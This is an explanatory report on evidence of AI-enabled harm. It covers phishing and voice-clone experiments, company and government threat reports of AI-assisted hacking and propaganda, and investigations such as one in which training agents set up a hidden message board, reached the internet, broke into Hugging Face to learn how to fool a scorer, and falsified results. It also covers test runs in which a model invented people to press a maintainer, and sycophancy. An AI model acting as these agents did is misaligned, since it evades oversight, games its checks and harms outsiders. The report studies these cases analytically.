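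These trials measured clicks, which are only the first step in a fraud. In the trial by Czybik and colleagues, the university also let the emails through its spam filter, which a criminal would have to get past. Models can also help to filter phishing emails. In the 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 15%, which would make a filter unusable in an office.

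### Cloned voices and generated faces

Voice cloning lets a telephone fraudster imitate a victim's relative fairly convincingly. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners. Half of the listeners heard pairs of recordings, and they took a person and that person's clone for the same speaker about 80% of the time. The other half judged whether a single voice was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

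Other studies have found broadly similar results. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many of them put people's accuracy between 60% and 80%. A background in computing makes no difference. Training can help, but in one large experiment described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), hearing examples beforehand improved people's performance only slightly.

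Two small studies from 2026 found that people did worse than chance at telling AI from humans. In one, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people heard the opening seconds of scam calls and correctly judged only 37.5% of the recordings as human or synthetic. The result may not generalize to other voices, because the study used only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and the humans read out scripted hesitations that may have made them sound artificial.

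*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026) also found that 47 listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. But they rated the quality of real and synthetic speech differently, so they had noticed a difference without recognising what it was.

Most of these listeners did not know the person whose voice they heard. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that people know the voices of their partners and friends in detail, so clones of those voices may be less convincing to them. If so, it would be harder to pose as someone's daughter than as an official from their bank. However, listeners in most experiments know that some voices are fake, while someone answering an ordinary call has no such warning.

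Generated faces can be even harder to detect. Barrington and colleagues cite studies in which people did no better than chance on still portraits, although people were right at least 80% of the time in a large study of fabricated political speeches on video. In Gray, Davis and colleagues' *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), people with exceptional face recognition, which few potential victims have, did better than people with ordinary ability.

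Recognising a synthetic voice may not protect people much. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults scam scenarios as recordings or transcripts. The caller's persuasiveness was the best predictor of whether people would comply, regardless of whether they thought the caller was human. Hanging up and calling back on a known number works against both human and AI callers.

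### What automation changes, and what it leaves

A model can now also hold the conversation that follows the first message. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a system called ViKing that phoned volunteers and tried to get sensitive information out of them. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it succeeded at substantial rates. The information was fictitious, so the volunteers had less reason to protect it than their own.

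The longest test of this kind concerned "romance baiting", in which a fraudster builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 people exchange messages for a week with two partners, one of which was a model, though the participants believed both were human. They reported more trust in the model, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operator. That is about ten people against four, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The study still shows that a model can pass as human through a week of messages.

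With automation, a tailored message costs a few cents, and the same model can write it in many languages and answer replies at any hour. Safeguards on the models do not reliably prevent this. In the 2024 phishing study, rewording the request got around most refusals. Gressel and colleagues tested three safety filters on romance-baiting conversations, and the filters flagged none of the conversations because each friendly message looks harmless on its own.

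Moving the money is harder to automate. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found victims and won their trust, then passed them on to senior staff, who took the money. The remaining 13% also laundered money and ran the technical systems. A model could take over much of the work of the 87%, but the operation would still need people to launder the proceeds. If it could not expand its laundering, completed frauds would grow more slowly than attempts. But an operation with few staff would not need a large compound that police could raid.

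Verification also remains an obstacle. A cloned voice does not give a thief access to the victim's bank account or to a relative's phone, though the thief may not need this access if the victim believes the story and approves the payment or reads out a security code. Banks can still delay an unusual transfer or question the customer about it. None of these trials took money from participants, so they do not show how often a model would succeed in getting a payment.

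## Observed misuse: what AI companies and security teams report

Outside experiments, criminals and governments use models against people who can lose money or private data. Most public knowledge of this comes from *threat reports*, in which AI companies and security firms describe misuse they have found. By November 2026, national cybersecurity agencies in several countries had also reported successful attacks by AI agents.

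### How investigators detect misuse

AI companies search their users' account records for misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, after finding them through automated checks and investigations. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), an article by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI for offensive tools such as malware.

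Account records are good evidence of what a model did, because they contain the user's requests and the model's replies, but weaker evidence of what happened to the victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company may see a propaganda campaign while someone is building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live.

After a break-in, a company may hire incident response specialists, such as Google's subsidiary Mandiant, to work out how the intruders got in and what they took. These investigators can often establish the damage, but the victim's computers may hold no record of whether the intruders used an AI model.

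Investigators sometimes also recover the attackers' programs, for example from a server the attackers left exposed. Language models tend to write code in a recognisable style, with tidy formatting and long explanatory comments. But people can write this way too, and an attacker can delete the comments. According to the news site CyberInsider, Google's threat reports draw on Mandiant's investigations, the tracking of known groups, and activity Google detects on its own platforms.

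### Biases in the reports

An AI company sees only the misuse of its own models. It loses track of attackers who switch to a rival's model, and attackers who run an open-weight model themselves may not appear in any company's records. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a suspected example, in which a group with alleged links to China ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had hacked. Attackers also steal other customers' access to commercial models, so the account records point to the wrong person. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an activist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access.

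Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic warns that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. By contrast, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) found that attackers most often use models as other users do, for research and troubleshooting. Published cases therefore cannot show how common serious misuse is, or how often it succeeds.

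Some of the publishers sell defences. Google published its November 2026 findings alongside *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a page that promotes its AI security product. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. It found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit copying. The safeguards may have deterred attackers, or some attackers may have escaped detection. However, Anthropic's reports also disclose that its products helped criminals, which makes those products look bad.

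A model's contribution to a real crime is especially hard to judge because, unlike in an experiment, there is no control group without the model. Anthropic estimates how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The estimate depends on what its investigators think the attackers could have done without AI.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes a hacker who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the operation affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen data included medical and financial records, and the hacker demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency.

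Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person with AI agents could now do what might once have required a team. In an interview that OODA Loop quotes, he also said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had still been very much involved in directing the operation. Claude may have carried out tasks at every stage under a person's direction, but "end-to-end" suggests more independence than that.

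Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation with less human involvement. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

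The attackers built a scaffold in which several instances of Claude worked on different parts of an intrusion. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. According to Anthropic's summary of the case, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

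The 80–90% estimate measures the amount of work, but people still made the most important choices. They selected the targets, decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and approved which data to take.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, because they had to check everything it reported. It often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported obtaining login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but some break-ins still succeeded.

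Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. Anthropic's report contained no internet addresses, file signatures or other traces that other security teams could look for in their own records, and it did not set out the evidence against the Chinese state. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary, which had given the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. The corrected version gives thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second".

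The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source hacking tools, which skilled people could have operated themselves. Claude therefore mainly did much of the work that a team would otherwise have done. A state can usually hire such a team anyway, so the added risk would be greater if groups with less money copied the method, as Anthropic expected them to.

### A zero-day exploit in May 2026

Google reported in May 2026 that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. A group of criminals planned to use it in a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, but an attacker would still have needed a valid user's login details. Google worked with the vendor to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack. It reported no victims.

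Google based its "high confidence" that the criminals had used AI on the code itself, since it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. The program contained many tutorial-like comments, an invented severity score, and textbook formatting typical of language models.

These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model for the code. Google argued that a model found the flaw based on its type, a mistake in the software's logic. Fuzzers and other conventional tools tend to miss such mistakes, while language models are increasingly good at noticing them.

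### Operations that Anthropic disrupted in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its hacking cases include the following:

| Operation | What the attackers obtained | Whom Anthropic suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage, mainly against Ukraine and European governments | Email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority | Russian state-linked hackers |
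| Data theft and extortion | Over a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and data on about 200 customers of a software company | Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective |
| Espionage and research into software flaws | Student data from an education company, and citizens' addresses and phone numbers from a Southeast Asian agency | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates |
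| Attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | One French-speaking activist |

The damage in these cases is more concrete than in 2025, although Anthropic measures it in stolen records rather than money. Some of it is based on the attackers' own claims. The extortionists, for example, said they could remotely control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

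The attributions are also easier to check than in 2025, because Anthropic published internet addresses and other traces from several operations. In the Russian case, Anthropic found its evidence consistent with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. In July 2026, Microsoft had separately described part of the same operation, in which the attackers reached their targets through hotel internet services.

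According to Anthropic, models had greatly reduced the labour and specialist knowledge that such campaigns required. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In the Russian operation, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it. Nearly all the methods were familiar, such as phishing and using stolen passwords, and no operation depended on an entirely new technique.

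More autonomy did not necessarily mean more damage. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic concluded that autonomy makes operations faster, larger and cheaper, but that their severity depends on many other things. People also kept control over which targets to attack and how to profit from what they stole. Senior staff likewise handled the money in the scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied.

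Autonomous operations could also fail. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but all attempts to reach the model failed. The attacker had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from another victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

### From six hours to no human involvement

Google's report of 8 September 2026 described a faster operation from the second quarter of the year. Someone who had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems set up AI agents there and used them to steal login details from others. The operation compromised thousands of credentials within six hours. The agents handled errors themselves, so the attacker did not have to supervise each step.

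Google suspected that the attacker wanted money, but named no one. Stolen credentials are hard to value, because some will no longer work and others may lead to an expensive break-in months later. The hacking techniques were not new. CyberInsider reports that Google considered the operation's speed and independence to be its significant features.

In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks in the wild, but two months later it said it had. In between, security researchers found a campaign that came close to full autonomy. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that began attacking more than 1,200 websites on 25 September. The hacker launched the agents and did not have to direct the attacks afterwards. Over the next few weeks, they breached about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker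 Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

The hacker paid about $5,000 to use models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. This comes to about $4 per website and $50 per breach, with a success rate of about 8%. By Carlini's cost argument, a price this low makes it worth attacking victims who yield only a few hundred dollars, if the hacker can turn access into money. Forlini does not say how much the hacker earned or the companies lost.

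In October 2026, another hacker used an autonomous agent to break into the accounts of 1.4% of users of OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Forlini reports that some users lost as much as $1,700. The sum is small, but it is an actual loss rather than a ransom demand.

Google then reported on 16 November 2026 that attackers had automated the whole process from finding a flaw to exploiting it. Google's analysts named the system "exploit_agent" (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It combined several AI agents and used both frontier models and locally run models. Whenever a vendor released a security update for certain widely used software, the system identified the flaw it fixed and automatically attacked it.

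Exploit_agent therefore used one-day flaws. The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested in 2024 relied on published descriptions of such flaws, but exploit_agent could work from the change in the code. Exploit_agent does not contradict Google's September statement, which, according to CyberInsider, referred specifically to systems that discover and exploit *zero-day* flaws without people.

"Without human involvement" describes only the break-in. People built the system and gave it access to models. They also seem to have chosen the victims, since data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

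Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case Google had identified in which models automated every stage and gained unauthorised access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described it more cautiously as a system set up to get as far as an *attempted* break-in without a person steering each step.

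There is little evidence of who was responsible. Google found comments in Russian in the system's files, including an instruction on where to enter access keys. This suggests that a Russian speaker wrote or operated the program, but criminals share and resell software, so the writer and the operator may be different people. Google did not name a group or government. Otto's account does not give the number of victims or their losses.

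Automation also has drawbacks for attackers. Google found that these tools worked faster but left conspicuous traces, which should help defenders who are watching. AI can produce a lot of useless attack code. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of an October update to the web programming language PHP, and most did not work. The number of published exploits may therefore rise faster than the danger.

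### Confirmation from governments

National cybersecurity agencies hear directly from victims and have less reason than companies to exaggerate, because they do not sell AI models or security products. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports the first five confirmed attacks by AI agents in Switzerland, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, a category that includes electricity and drinking water suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, but neither caused a major disruption.

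The Swiss agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were. The agents often searched for known weaknesses that the owners had not yet fixed, and changed methods when defences responded.

The four successes in five attacks are not a reliable measure of how often AI agents succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation that blocks an attack may not notice that an agent was behind it or may see no reason to report it. The count was also unsettled, since two days earlier the agency had written that the attackers had succeeded in every case known at that point, and it did not explain the change.

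Other European agencies reported similar attacks in the same week. Italy's incident response team said it had observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours. Britain's NCSC said some recent AI-assisted attacks had interrupted online services and others had given attackers a foothold for further attacks.

Evidence of financial loss is clearer in India. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a November warning from CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. CERT-In said AI-assisted attackers had caused unauthorised payments at banks, other financial firms and companies that process government-linked payments. In one campaign, agents had cut the time between first access and final impact from days to a few hours.

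CERT-In did not say how much money the attackers took or who was behind the incidents in this warning. It had earlier linked a wave of AI-driven attacks on Indian financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon. The Indian Cybercrime Coordination Centre described the unauthorised transactions in attacks on banks and lenders as "multi-crore". A crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000, so the total was at least a few hundred thousand dollars and may have been far more.

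Besides breaking in, the attackers had to get the payments through legitimate systems, which they did by exploiting weak checks on who could approve them. CERT-In's account establishes that AI-assisted attackers got past these checks, which none of the phishing trials tested. It does not establish that a model planned the theft, or that the attackers would have failed without one.

### Influence campaigns and their reach

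Governments and the firms they hire also use models for propaganda. In May 2026, Google reported that people in Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia were using AI to research, write and translate political material. Google had not found the generated material in circulation, and it concluded that none of these attempts had led to breakthrough capabilities for influence campaigns. However, it suspected that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had used voice cloning to impersonate real journalists.

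Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within a single community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

One of the largest operations by output had little effect. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which used Claude to write and rewrite articles for different political sides. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts promoted or commented on them. Most of the articles Anthropic found attracted little visible response. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because the content had not spread beyond the agency's own sites and accounts. It could not identify the customers.

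A smaller operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare pro-Russian and anti-French material for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. Outside investigators had tipped off Anthropic about the network and independently confirmed who was involved, so the attribution does not depend on Anthropic's account records alone. The model made the material cheaper to produce, but the radio station provided the audience. Across the nine cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the content.

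Some operators used Claude to make weak claims look reliable. Anthropic reports that in an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Russian state media also produced false claims about Moldova's president before the country's September 2025 election. Other operators invented biographies for fictional reporters and gave them AI-generated profile photos. However, most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine response.

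Unlike the persuasion experiments, Google and Anthropic did not measure opinions before and after a campaign. But their findings fit the trial by Velez and colleagues, in which covert persuasion failed largely because few people saw much of it.

AI propaganda may also have low reach partly because companies catch some campaigns early. Anthropic often detects a campaign while the operators are still preparing it, and in several cases it closed the accounts before the campaign had built an audience. These campaigns might have reached more people with more time. A campaign that uses an open-weight model would not face this kind of interruption.

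### Surveillance of individuals

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists state surveillance among the main kinds of misuse in the September 2026 report. Anthropic describes systems that people built to identify and monitor dissidents. Some influence operations also involved surveillance. The operator in the Central African Republic kept updated information on opposition politicians. In another case, someone cloned an activist's account to talk to the activist's contacts inside Iran, and compiled profiles of other Iranians' arrest histories.

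Private individuals can do something similar. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political groups also built a search site for exposing people connected with a political movement. It combined newly stolen data with tens of millions of rows from earlier breaches, including health identifiers and information from justice systems, and let visitors look people up by name. The activist built the site alone, using Claude for much of the programming.

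In these cases, the model wrote software and organised large amounts of personal data, work that might otherwise have needed several specialists. The harm is hard to measure because victims may never learn that someone is watching them. Unlike propaganda, surveillance can do serious harm without a large audience, as when a government uses it to find and arrest one dissident.

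## Case investigations: harm that no user intended

The hackers and propagandists in the threat reports intended to do harm. Models can also cause harm that no user intended, and the best evidence of this comes from detailed investigations of single events. An investigation can trace what caused the harm, but it can't show how often such harm happens, because that also depends on how many times the same models did similar work without incident.

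### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The Californian public broadcaster KQED points out that the models had instructions to hack, but none to break into another company.

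OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence:

- In May and June, agents in training found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not know about the message board or how much the agents were communicating.
- On 8 July, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks set up a new message board.
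- On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that were exposed on the internet, and shared them.
- On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and the next day they gained administrator-level control of several groups of them.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

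Wijk and colleagues investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when it began. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues attribute roughly 5% to Sol itself.

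### Why the agents did it

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the hacking. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got each flag. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got the flags, so neither the search nor the attack could have raised their scores.

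Explanations for the attack differ slightly. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the test answers, and OpenAI also describes looking up solutions as a main driver. Wijk and colleagues found that learning about the scorer mattered more, since many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. They could read the agents' written reasoning, which is more direct evidence than the pattern of the attack, although this reasoning may not fully explain the agents' behaviour.

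Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another waited until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full transcripts, far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. In at least 96 of the transcripts, the investigated agents had falsified results, though the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential material. The investigation is strong evidence of what the investigated agents did, but it did not cover how training had produced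 the behaviour or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern.

OpenAI investigated the training and found that attempts to cheat by probing the test system had become more common during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then rewarded them. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July.

### The damage and the lawsuit

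According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, data or software. They could have done much more with administrator-level control.

The consequences for OpenAI were larger. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It called the incident a "warning shot". It calculated that its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, the software and instructions around the public version of ChatGPT made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. If that figure is right, the danger was much greater inside the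 company than for its ordinary customers.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama opened an investigation into OpenAI in August. California sued the company on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for interference with rights that a whole community shares. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any resulting profits. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

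Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Even if a court accepts the higher figure, it does not give a rate without the total number of tests. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company also pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it had added.

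### Similar incidents at other organisations

Other disclosures support at least part of OpenAI's reply. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a test by Irregular in which OpenAI's models, given internet access by mistake, broke into a real website that had the same name as the fictional company they were meant to attack. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case the week before. Meta and Google also reported incidents in August and September. In Google's case, a model accessed three outside systems without authorisation.

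AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in late July. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

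In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, rather than any technical barrier. Unlike OpenAI's agents, AISI's agents had not escaped. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and a mistake in some of the instructions made the task look impossible.

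### How often it happens in simulations

These incidents could not show how common such behaviour is, so AISI built a simulation to measure how often it occurs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios in which an agent has failed repeatedly at a hacking challenge and appears to have internet access by accident. A *supply-chain attack* plants harmful code in software that the target uses, and in these scenarios it would harm people with no part in the challenge. Another model simulated the whole environment, so no real person was at risk.

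Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then extended the test to eight models. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 29% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 8% |
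| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 6% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | – | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | – | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | – | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | 0% |

The rate rose with each release among OpenAI's models and fell sharply after Mythos 5 among Anthropic's. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well.

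AISI designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour and again switched off the filters, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. In 89% of its November runs, GPT-6 Astra's output also described the results it was given as fabricated, and the model might act differently if it treated them as real. Astra did better in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, where it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. The two findings are compatible, because Astra may be better behaved than Sol in everyday work and worse when it faces a hacking task that it cannot solve.

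Clear instructions prevented most full attacks. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attacked most often and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

Mythos 5 could recognise an attack as harmful when asked and still carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident for the model and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked the model directly, it usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in all 25 runs. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. The model often justified the attack with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but it never made equally bad arguments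 that the maintainer was real. The researchers suspect that training had favoured whatever reasoning let the model finish its task.

### Whether loss of control needs AGI

The incidents of 2026 show that loss of control does not depend on AGI, contrary to Transformer's article, which treats it as the one danger that does. This holds if "loss of control" means that AI systems act against their developer's intentions, on a large scale, for days before the developer notices. The agents at Hugging Face did this even though their judgment was poor enough that they spent most of that time trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Their number and their ability to share discoveries partly made up for what each one lacked.

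The claim can still be true of a lasting takeover, the subject of Baum's assessment. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and many had already stopped the day before, when their runs ended. They were working toward a passing score, and nothing in the investigation suggests that they were trying to survive or gain power for its own sake. They could be stopped because they ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and had not copied themselves elsewhere. Agents that had done so would be harder to stop.

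### GPT-4o and flattery

A chatbot can harm a vulnerable user without access to tools. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, even when users described delusions or bad decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the company's standard tests did not measure flattery, and the users who tried the update in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

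Flattery measurably affects people who are not in crisis. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and were more inclined to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, the results are evidence that flattery caused these differences. However, the experiments studied personal conflicts and do not show that flattery can contribute to a suicide.

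### Deaths and lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

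He died two weeks before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' lawsuit is about how GPT-4o behaved before that update. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits followed in California, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

Families have also sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which has close ties to the company, agreed to settle several of these cases. A settlement compensates a family without a court deciding whether the service caused the harm.

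State governments have since begun suing too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as the first by a state over a chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the human-like design and weak safeguards exposed minors to physical and mental harm. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). Florida accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of knowingly putting profit before users' safety.

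The chat records in such cases show what the model wrote and how the person answered, so they are better evidence than the mere fact that someone who died by suicide had used a chatbot. But they cannot establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Lawyers also choose the cases with the most shocking records, and people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help have no reason to sue.

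### Users in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

The figures show that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their crises. Suicidal thoughts are common. In a government survey, about 1.4% of American adults reported having made a suicide plan during 2023. Many such people will use any popular chatbot, so the useful question is whether it makes them better or worse. OpenAI said that a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. The company ran these tests itself, and they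 measured the replies rather than the effect on users.

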